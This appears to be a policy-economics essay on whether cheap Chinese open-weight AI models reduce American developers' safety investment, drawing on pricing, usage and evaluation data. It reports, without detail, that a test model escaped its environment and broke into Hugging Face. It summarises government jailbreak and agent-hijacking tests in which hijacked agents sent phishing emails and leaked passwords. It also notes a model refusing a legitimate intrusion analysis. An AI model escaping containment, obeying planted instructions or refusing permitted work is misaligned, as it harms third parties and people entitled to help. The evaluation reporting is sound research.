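# Do Cheap Foreign AI Models Undermine Domestic Developers' Spending on Safety?

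## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing share of routine office work. The leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run their best models on computers they control and charge customers for the text the models read and write. Many Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, release open-weight models instead. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own or rented computers, and alter it without the developer's involvement.

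Buyers have practical reasons to want open-weight models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, attribute the appeal of DeepSeek's early releases to the fact that they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where other models performed better. Using an open-weight model still costs money, because someone has to pay for the computers that run it. Companies outside China, including OpenAI, Nvidia and the French company Mistral, have also released open-weight models.

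The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, points out that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. It adds that users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model more easily than from one they reach only through its developer's servers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing them from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

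That committee spent seven months working with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party to study why American companies adopt these models. Its report opens with the complaint that a foreign technology has again arrived "at a price American competitors cannot match". Such complaints are old and usually concern jobs or dependence on a rival power. The complaint here is that cheap competition also reduces the money and effort that go into making AI safe.

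### Four links

The argument runs as a chain:

1. Buyers move some of their AI use from a domestic developer's model to a cheaper foreign one.
2. The cheaper model has had less safety work.
3. The domestic developer loses sales, or cuts its prices to keep them, and earns a smaller margin.
4. The developer then spends less on safety than it otherwise would.

If all four links hold, cheap foreign models reduce the care that goes into the AI people use, both by drawing users to less careful suppliers and by making careful suppliers less careful. The conclusion depends on every link, so someone who gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 24% chance.

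One step in the argument fails if companies use a cheap model only for work they would never have given to an expensive one, because AI use then grows and the domestic developer loses nothing. Substitution, in economics, means that a buyer moves use from one supplier to another. Even then, the number of queries that move can be a misleading measure of the developer's loss. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to handle 95% of business queries eventually, with OpenAI or Anthropic perhaps getting the remaining 5%. The effect on the two companies would depend on how much customers pay for that 5%.

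Neither a model's country of origin nor its low price shows that it has had less safety work. The House committee attributes Chinese prices partly to state investment funds and subsidised computing. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter essay on a Moonshot model of July 2026, gives more weight to efficient training. If a cheap foreign model is as well tested as its expensive domestic rival, the domestic developer may still lose money, but buyers who switch are not rewarding neglect of safety.

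A developer's margins can shrink even if no customers leave, because the threat of leaving may be enough to make it lower its prices. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reported that OpenAI would cut the prices of two models by 80% and 20%, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise on one of its models. A price cut can also bring in new customers, so the company may lose less overall than the loss per sale implies.

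The last link compares a developer's safety spending with what it would have spent without cheap rivals. A developer whose safety budget rises every year may still be spending less than it otherwise would, and one whose budget falls may be cutting for an unrelated reason. Lambert argues that strong open models leave closed developers with less profit to reinvest, and also lead investors to value those companies less and so fund them less. His argument is about investment in future models generally, so it applies to safety only if safety spending is cut too. Lambert also welcomes the resulting slowdown because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities. On that view, developers might have smaller safety budgets but also a smaller safety problem to address.

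Many of the people who make or reject this argument have money at stake. Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that developers of closed models stand to gain when governments look harder at open ones. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied seeking protection from competition and says that banning American businesses from using such models would do nothing about the dangers that worry him. These financial interests are a reason to check the claims on both sides, and each of the argument's four links can be checked.

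### What safety investment includes

Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff a developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to find and reduce the harm its models could do. Before release, developers run evaluations to test whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also ask people to attack the model to find its weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. They train it to refuse dangerous requests and screen what users type and what the model returns. Alignment research has the broader aim of making models pursue what their developers intend, when training rewards only a rough approximation of it. Security work protects the model's weights from theft and keeps experimental models inside their test environments.

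After a model is released, staff and software monitor it for misuse and block the accounts responsible. This monitoring depends on the developer or another company running the model as a service. If a customer downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the developer can't monitor its use, however thorough the tests before release. Switching from a hosted model to a downloaded one can therefore remove a layer of protection even when both developers spent the same amount on safety.

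Delaying a release for safety testing may be one of the larger costs of safety work, though it never appears as a line in a budget. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who was working at OpenAI by July 2026, argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that a new model earns good margins for only a few months, until competitors match it, so each week of delay uses up part of the time a developer has to recover its costs. Ball was objecting to government limits on releases, but the same reasoning applies to a developer that chooses to wait. If cheap rivals catch up sooner, the profitable period gets shorter and each week of extra testing takes up a larger share of it.

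*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a mathematical model of an AI developer and the companies that buy from it, defines safety spending more narrowly. It counts the additional data and training that make everyday errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, less common, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Under any definition, a developer could spend a great deal on safety and still release a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable and that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use.

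### Who gets the benefit

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price does not reflect it. The textbook example is factory smoke, which harms the neighbours but does not affect what the buyer pays the factory.

Some harms from AI fall on the customer. Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to pay for a safer model. Other harms fall on strangers. When someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without their consent, as Bengio and colleagues note, the harm falls on the victim, who has no contract with anyone involved. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models that had not agreed to the test.

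The same incident shows that benefits can spill over too. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, a closed American model refused to help Hugging Face analyse the intrusion because its safeguards treated the request as an attempt at hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A full account of the cheap models would have to weigh such benefits against the harms.

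Externalities lead a company that looks only to its own profit to spend too little. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a developer $10 million, save the developer and its customers $4 million in accidents, and spare strangers $20 million. Society as a whole would gain $14 million from the test, and the developer would lose $6 million by running it. Tsoy finds a second gap, which opens even when strangers do not enter the calculation. In that model the developer's profit is

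profit = fees from customers − cost of running the model − the developer's own safety investment

and the customers bear the cost of accidents. A safer model pays the developer only to the extent that customers will pay higher fees for it. Because the developer and its customers bargain over fees, the developer collects part of the gain and may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry's own profits.

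Lawsuits, regulation, reputation and the convictions of staff all encourage developers to spend on safety, and developers do spend on it. But the shortfall in that spending would exist even in a country with a single AI developer and no imports. Anyone who blames cheap foreign models must therefore show that they make the shortfall larger. Bengio and colleagues think competition can do this when testing causes a developer to lose market share.

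### Leakage and incentive erosion

Two different claims often travel under the same complaint.

Leakage occurs when strict rules or costly safety work at home make the domestic product more expensive, slower to arrive or less useful, so buyers go elsewhere and harm rises outside the rule's reach. For example, a country might require its cement works to fit filters, leading builders to import cement from unfiltered works across the border. Similarly, a law might require three months of testing before an AI model is released, leading software companies to use a less-tested foreign model in the meantime.

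In incentive erosion, cheap competitors reduce what a domestic firm gains from taking care, so the firm takes less care. For example, when cheap cement arrives from abroad, a domestic cement works puts off replacing its worn filters. Similarly, when customers switch to a cheap foreign open-weight model, an American developer shortens its testing.

Incentive erosion can happen without any rule, while leakage can happen without any domestic firm lowering its standards. They also require different evidence. A researcher looking for leakage measures what buyers use and how much harm occurs where the rule doesn't apply. One looking for incentive erosion has to look inside domestic firms and estimate what they would have done without the foreign rivals. Switching alone doesn't prove either, because if a Chinese model is cheap thanks to subsidies or clever engineering, buyers would have moved to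 it even if American developers had spent nothing on safety.

David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, made the leakage claim when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with policies such as approval of models before release, and that other countries would not follow its rules. But Washington had not settled on detailed safety standards for American models, so his argument was largely about future rules.

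In other versions of the claim, suppliers move instead of buyers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early paper on competition and safety, warned that AI companies can relocate easily, so national rules might lead countries to compete for them. The United Nations University describes developers moving to places with lighter requirements until avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "leakage" to mean computing that moves to another state or country to escape a tax on data centres.

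The clearest statement of incentive erosion comes from a developer, Anthropic. *2028* (2026), its policy paper on rivalry between the United States and China, predicts that in a neck-and-neck race private firms in both countries will feel pressure to release models faster, "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures". It adds that governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind, which is known as regulatory chill. Anthropic's concern is a close race in capability, though, and price is a separate matter, because the developer of the best model can still lose routine business to a model that costs a tenth as much.

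Confusing the two claims leads to the wrong remedy. If the problem is leakage, a government can loosen the rule or apply it to imports as well. Loosening the rule does little about incentive erosion, because the developer still faces the same rivals and is now free to do even less on safety.

### Why pollution is the natural comparison

People have made both claims about environmental regulation for decades. A power station that cleans its exhaust pays the whole cost, while the people downwind get most of the benefit, much as strangers benefit when a developer checks whether its model can help to make a weapon. A government can also require filters at its own steelworks but not at foreign ones, just as American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its model's weights.

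The comparison is useful mainly because the record is long. The United States passed its modern Clean Air Act in 1970, and other rich countries adopted strict laws around the same time. Economists have had about fifty years of data on trade, factories and spending to study whether strict rules drive production abroad and whether cheap imports make the remaining firms less careful. They have also studied remedies such as the border adjustment, a charge on imports equal to what domestic producers pay for the same harm. Just Security's proposal for AI follows similar reasoning without the charge. Every sufficiently capable model, domestic or foreign, would have to pass the same safety tests before entering the American market.

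A ProMarket article on carbon border charges warns that policymakers may overestimate the risk of leakage if they assume that firms have a strong and general tendency to relocate. AI policymakers could make the same mistake, and they have far less data to correct it.

Carbon and AI differ in ways that limit the comparison between them. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), which discusses permits for computing power, notes that "compute is not harm". A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a factory emits it, whereas the same amount of computing can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one. A border charge would also be harder to collect on AI models than on steel. Steel has to pass through a port, where officials can weigh it and charge the importer, but anyone with an internet connection can download and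 copy a model's published weights.

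## How far buyers are switching to cheaper foreign models

Businesses that build on a language model usually pay by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than the average English word. They pay a higher rate for the tokens a model writes (output) than for the tokens it reads (input). Willison (2026), whose blog tracks these rates, recorded the following list prices in October and November 2026, in US dollars per million tokens.

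| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from 1 December | Google (US) | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI (US) | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Moonshot's best model costs a quarter as much per token as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it scores close to them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every major model through the same tests, gave it 55 points in October, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Moonshot's model costs exactly as much as OpenAI's mid-priced model and twenty times as much as OpenAI's cheapest, so a buyer who wants to pay less doesn't have to buy from China.

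List prices are a poor guide to what a job costs, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Many write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for all of it. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $5,324 with GPT-6 Astra and $8,708 with Claude Opus 5.5, although Astra's price per token was two and a half times higher. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, cost $3,658, a little over a quarter of the $13,129 for Claude Fable 5.1. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max cost $4,935, nearly as much as Astra.

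Failures also reduce the savings from cheaper models. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, published in July, put the average cost of one test task at $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Fable. If K3 completed 60% of a company's tasks and Fable 90%, the cost per finished task would be about $1.58 for K3 and $3.06 for Fable, a smaller gap than the cost per task suggests. The cost of finding and repairing K3's mistakes would narrow it further.

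### What the usage figures count

Nobody publishes a full account of which models businesses use. Most claims about switching rely on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection and switch between them by editing one line of code. OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens they process.

The Chinese share of that traffic has risen, though not steadily. A study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models went from 1.2% of use in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025 (reported by ARY News in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*). Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the share of open models from all countries then fell from 45% of OpenRouter's tokens in August 2025 to 25% in December.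 They attribute the fall to closed models from Elon Musk's xAI, above all Grok Code Fast 1, which many programmers adopted.

Use of Chinese models began rising again in 2026. According to The Economist, OpenRouter's customers used models from the top American and top Chinese developers about equally in May. By mid-July, Axios reported, the five most-used models all came from Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai.

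All this happened before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. K3 drew attention because it came close to the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and because Moonshot promised to publish its weights within weeks. The OpenAI price cuts that Liu reported came two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that such cuts often come months after a launch, whereas these came after three weeks, and that cheap Chinese models had added to the pressure to cut prices. OpenAI attributed the cuts to engineering that made the models cheaper to run. Both explanations may be right, because competition affects whether a company passes its savings on to customers.

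Worry about losing access to American models, as well as price, pushed buyers towards Chinese models that summer. In June the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable for about three weeks while it tried to limit the model to American citizens. The Economist found that this led many companies to try open-weight models, which do not depend on a single supplier. Some of the June surge therefore came from companies protecting themselves against such government action, and would have occurred even if Chinese models had cost more.

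OpenRouter's rankings also exaggerate what American developers have lost, because they are based on tokens rather than spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12% of the platform's tokens and roughly half of its spending. If so, Anthropic's tokens cost about seven times as much on average as other developers' tokens. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found a similar imbalance over a longer period, with closed models handling 80% of tokens and earning more than 95% of revenue.

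The platform's customers are also unusual. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes them as application developers who want to be able to switch, and who are therefore the buyers most sensitive to price and ability. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use ChatGPT or another developer's own app.

OpenRouter is also small. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimated the company's annual revenue at $140 million in July 2026. If that comes mostly from its fee of about 5% on purchases, customers were spending a little under $3 billion a year through it. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

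Marketplace figures can, on the other hand, understate switching, because they leave out companies that download a Chinese model and run it on their own machines. Download counts may include those companies, but they don't measure use, since a single download may serve a million customers or none and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly. The Next Web's *The 'death zone'* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed Meta's Llama in total downloads. But Llama's weights were free too, so a programmer who replaced Llama with Qwen took no licence fee away from Meta.

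The Next Web also repeated, without a source, that roughly 80% of American AI startups use Chinese open models. The number comes from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who said in 2025 that if a startup pitching to the firm was using an open-source model, there was about an 80% chance that the model was Chinese. This was his impression, and it covered only startups using open models. If a quarter of startups used open models, about one in five would use a Chinese one. Even those might have used it for a small part of their work and paid Anthropic for the rest.

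The chief executive of Siemens, the German engineering company, also said he saw "no disadvantages" in Chinese models and cited their cost and flexibility. Such statements show that big buyers no longer rule these models out, but not how much work they give them. Willison quotes the technologist Drew Breunig on how programmers reacted to Fable's high price in the summer of 2026. They began to sort their work and found that Claude Opus, GPT-5.6, K3 "and even GLM", a Z.ai model, were good enough for most of it. Two of those substitutes, Claude Opus and GPT-5.6, are American, and Opus comes from Anthropic itself.

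### How buyers respond to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in use that follows a 1% change in price. If it is −0.7, a 10% price cut raises use by about 7%, and the seller's revenue falls by about 4%. A price cut raises revenue only if the elasticity is more negative than −1.

Estimates of price elasticity from OpenRouter data fall on either side of −1. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of −1.1 by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Customers should respond most strongly to price when products are nearly identical, so Demirer and colleagues expect demand for AI as a whole to respond less. Zhang and colleagues compared different models of equal measured ability and estimated −0.7.

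Ability had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation better than another had about fifteen times the market share at the same price. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost, and price changes on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. Developers rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale, so they compete on price mostly by releasing new models that do more for the money, such as K3.

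The finding most relevant to foreign competition comes from *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University that estimated how customers switch between open and closed models when prices rise. A 10% rise in the price of one closed model increased the use of another closed model by about 1.3%, and of an open model by less than 0.1%. These estimates suggest that OpenAI faces much stronger price competition from Google than from DeepSeek.

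I would not lean heavily on that result, however.

 

Lisk's data end in February 2026, before the Chinese surge, and the method requires an assumption about how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter. Prices seldom change, so the estimate by Zhang and colleagues mostly compares expensive models with cheap ones. If the expensive models have strengths that benchmarks miss, buyers will look less sensitive to price than they are. Their elasticity of −0.7 is also hard to reconcile with profit-seeking, since a company facing it could increase its profit by raising prices.

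OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* gives more direct evidence from a large price change in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's Terra and Luna models were discounted on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. For most of that time, Terra cost 60% less than before and Luna 90% less. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose by about a tenth. Customers therefore spent more than twice as much on Terra as before and about 1.4 times as much on Luna.

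Both models were less than three weeks old when the sale began, so some of that growth would have happened without it. OpenRouter also earns a fee on purchases, so it benefits if people believe that discounts work. Still, about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other developers, and roughly 32% of the customers who had used the models still used them in the six days after the sale. OpenRouter pooled all the competitors, so we don't know how much of the loss fell on Chinese developers, but the episode shows that an American company can win back use by cutting prices.

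How much a developer loses when a customer tries a rival depends on how customers divide their work. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that the users of each of four popular apps relied on a mixture of models. Companies that buy through Microsoft's cloud service concentrate their work more, according to Demirer and colleagues. The share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to nearly 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, yet most of those companies still sent over 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret the rest as experiments. Nearly all the popular models on the service then came from OpenAI, so the data show how companies divide their work but not whether they switch to foreign models. If companies divide their work the same way when they try Chinese models, an American developer would lose little revenue to experiments but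 almost all of a company's business if that company changed its main model.

Many buyers have passed up available savings. Nagle and Yue calculated that open models cost about 84% less than closed ones and matched their performance within three to six months. They estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and better on benchmarks. Possible reasons for staying include the trouble of switching, brand loyalty and distrust of foreign suppliers. A company that stays because switching is troublesome may leave once someone makes it easy, so the low rate of switching in 2025 is weak evidence about switching in 2027.

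### Lost work and new work

Suppose a software company sends 100 million tokens a month to an American model. A cheap Chinese model appears, and the company now sends 80 million tokens a month to the American model and 420 million to the Chinese one. The American developer's share of the company's tokens has fallen from 100% to 16%, but its sales to the company have fallen by only a fifth. Of the tokens sent to the Chinese model, 20 million replaced American ones. The other 400 million are for work the company would not have paid for at the old price, such as summarising every customer call instead of a sample.

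Something similar happened across OpenRouter in June 2026. The Economist reported that use of American models rose by two-thirds that month while use of Chinese models tripled. If the two groups had started from equal use in May, the American share of their combined traffic would have dropped from 50% to about 36%, even though American developers sold far more than before. They might have sold even more without Chinese rivals, but usage data can't show whether they would have.

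Fradkin tried to separate switching from new use by looking at what happened to older models when a new one came out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell immediately, while use of rival models barely changed. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash attracted heavy use that same month, but use of comparable models didn't visibly fall. Fradkin concluded that Gemini had mostly enlarged the market. The method can't rule out coincidence, such as a large app joining OpenRouter in the same week, and the study doesn't directly cover the Chinese models of 2026. But it shows that a cheap model can become popular largely through new work.

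The risk to developers of premium models also depends on the kind of work. Demirer and colleagues found in late 2025 that OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank highly). Translation was already so cheap that a premium developer would lose little by giving it up. Programming is a greater risk because it makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies. Programmers want models close to the best available, and Zhang and colleagues found that leading models lose half their share of programming traffic in about nine weeks.

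According to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It could not have grown that much if buyers had been leaving in large numbers. Quarter-on-quarter growth did slow, from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Those rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so the company added about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

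The slowdown coincided with the release of K3 and the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter, but a company that more than doubles its revenue in three months would struggle to do so again in any market. The company could still have lost sales to cheap rivals without the loss appearing in its accounts. For example, if revenue would have grown by 60% in the third quarter without that competition, to about $18.5 billion, the company lost $1.5 billion in sales.

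### Cheap rivals at home

Recent prices suggest that domestic developers could not keep their prices up even if foreign models went away, although the argument about foreign models rests on the assumption that they could. Willison described a "price war" when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within an hour of each other in autumn 2026. Meta then entered the cheapest part of the market with Muse Ember, which costs the same as GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 for short requests. OpenAI's mid-priced Sol now costs half what it did in the GPT-5.6 generation. Google has instead raised prices, doubling the introductory price of its two leading Gemini 4 models on 1 December.

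American companies are also giving models away. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026 and promoted it as an alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests, so Ergo does not yet replace the best Chinese models. The startup Thinking Machines released an open-weight model in the same week as K3, and Nvidia is expanding its own family of open-weight models.

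Companies that sell neither the best model nor the cheapest are the most exposed to cheap foreign models. The Next Web, borrowing a phrase from Bloomberg, calls their position a "death zone", because free models undercut them while the leaders keep the customers who will pay for quality. Free American models would put the same pressure on them. Nvidia expects open models to increase demand for its chips, and Amazon rents out the computers on which customers run them, so both can profit from free models.

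## Whether the cheaper models are less tested, and whether that is why they are cheap

American companies sell cheap models too, so the claim that cheaper models have had less safety work has to be checked for each developer. "Less tested" can mean that a developer skipped a test, that it ran the test but kept the results private, or that its model does badly when tested. Only skipping the test is sure to save money, since a private test costs as much as a published one and a developer can spend heavily on safeguards that fail. Outsiders can rarely tell a skipped test from an unpublished one, but they can test the released model.

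### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published the longest series of such tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

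Two of its tests concerned safety. In the first, testers sent the models openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, responded to 94% of these requests, while the American models responded to 8%. The second tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as sorting email. Testers planted instructions meant to divert the agents from their work. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

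Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced these results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", which is a reason to check them against other evidence. A Democratic congressman complained in a letter to Lutnick that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing findings on censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). But CAISI's later reports include results favorable to Chinese developers, which makes a simple bias less plausible.

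In May 2026, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models but cheaper than a comparable American one on most tests. The report covered only ability and cost, so it neither confirmed nor overturned the poor safety results of DeepSeek's earlier models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, covers safeguards and reports mixed results. Testers gave the model 30 hacking requests, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, then repeated them using whichever of 30 published jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Testers also gave it ten tasks, with no stated bad intent, that involved building a working attack on a flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and it refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology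 questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

GLM-5.2 did better when testers tried to hijack it. None of 31 published attacks succeeded. CAISI also used software that kept rewriting its attacks until one worked. This took longer with GLM-5.2 than with other open-weight models, but less time than with closed American ones.

Part of the gap comes from how CAISI set up the safeguard tests. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters running. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, as a company hosting them privately might do. A customer who uses GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service may get more protection, and CAISI warns that tests there could give different results. In a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek rated its R1 model alone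 as about as safe as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and considerably safer with the risk controls that DeepSeek runs on its own service, which people who download R1 don't get.

Other testers have reached harsher conclusions about GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses, and that the model refused none of them. This need not contradict CAISI's findings, because its testers also met no refusals when their hacking tasks stated no malicious purpose. A model that looks for criminal wording will stop only the criminals who reveal their purpose.

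Moonshot's Kimi K3 was no better guarded. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks. The testers had switched off the filters on the American models to measure their full ability, so the study can't show how much better those models' safeguards are. It does show that K3 was less dangerous than the best American models when used by skilled attackers. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Across 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20.

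These tests cover three Chinese developers and focus heavily on hacking. On them, the Chinese models do worse than leading American ones, by widely varying margins. A common jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's 2025 models almost every time, but ten months later it mostly failed on Z.ai's.

### What developers report about their own tests

The most systematic comparison of developers' own safety work is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven experts to grade it. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

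| Developer | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
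| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grade depends on whether a developer tests its best model for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders do the same. The grade for current harms depends largely on how its models behave in public safety tests and on its record on matters such as privacy and past incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba failed on risk assessment but did better than Meta and xAI on current harms. Their models therefore behave tolerably by ordinary standards, and the graders faulted the two companies for a lack of evidence about the most serious dangers.

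The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of whether DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a network, or whether either model would deceive its users. Either company may have run such tests privately. Z.ai probably did run some, because it told the Institute that it released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but it published no details of them. It did publish GLM-5's score on a test of finding software flaws, but presented it as evidence of the model's skill. No outside organisation tested GLM-5 before release.

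In the Institute's survey, Z.ai reported a policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI publishes far more about its tests but reported having no written requirement to notify any outside body.

Differences in law explain part of the difference in paperwork. Chinese rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require companies offering services to the public to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before launch. Companies must also label AI-generated content and make their models refuse certain requests. Penalties for breaking China's binding rules can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A national technical standard explains how to do the assessment, and regulators use it to judge compliance even though it is formally voluntary. Much of this work happens between the company and the state, so it produces no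 public safety report.

The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that requires tests for the dangers American developers focus on in their reports, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. A draft standard from Shanghai lists these dangers but requires evaluation only of hacking. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends broader tests but does not require them. A Chinese developer may therefore spend a good deal on compliance while doing little about the harms to people abroad that concern this argument.

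Chinese researchers have studied those harms too. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a voluntary framework that sets warning levels and "red lines" for dangers including biological weapons, hacking and uncontrolled AI research. A companion study tested Chinese and American models against these thresholds and found that none had crossed a red line. As of June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published frameworks of their own.

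The index is an imperfect measure of safety work. It rewards publication, so private tests count much the same as tests never run. Companies also get credit for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised. The gap between the leaders and the Chinese companies is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but the order of the bottom five developers means little.

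The main reason not to divide the market by nationality is that some American releases have thin documentation. For Grok 4.1, xAI assigned no risk level, reported no tests of whether the model could automate AI research and did not mention outside testers. xAI and DeepSeek both received a D in the previous edition of the index, from winter 2025. The customers who moved from open models to xAI's coding model in late 2025 were therefore switching to a developer graded no higher than DeepSeek.

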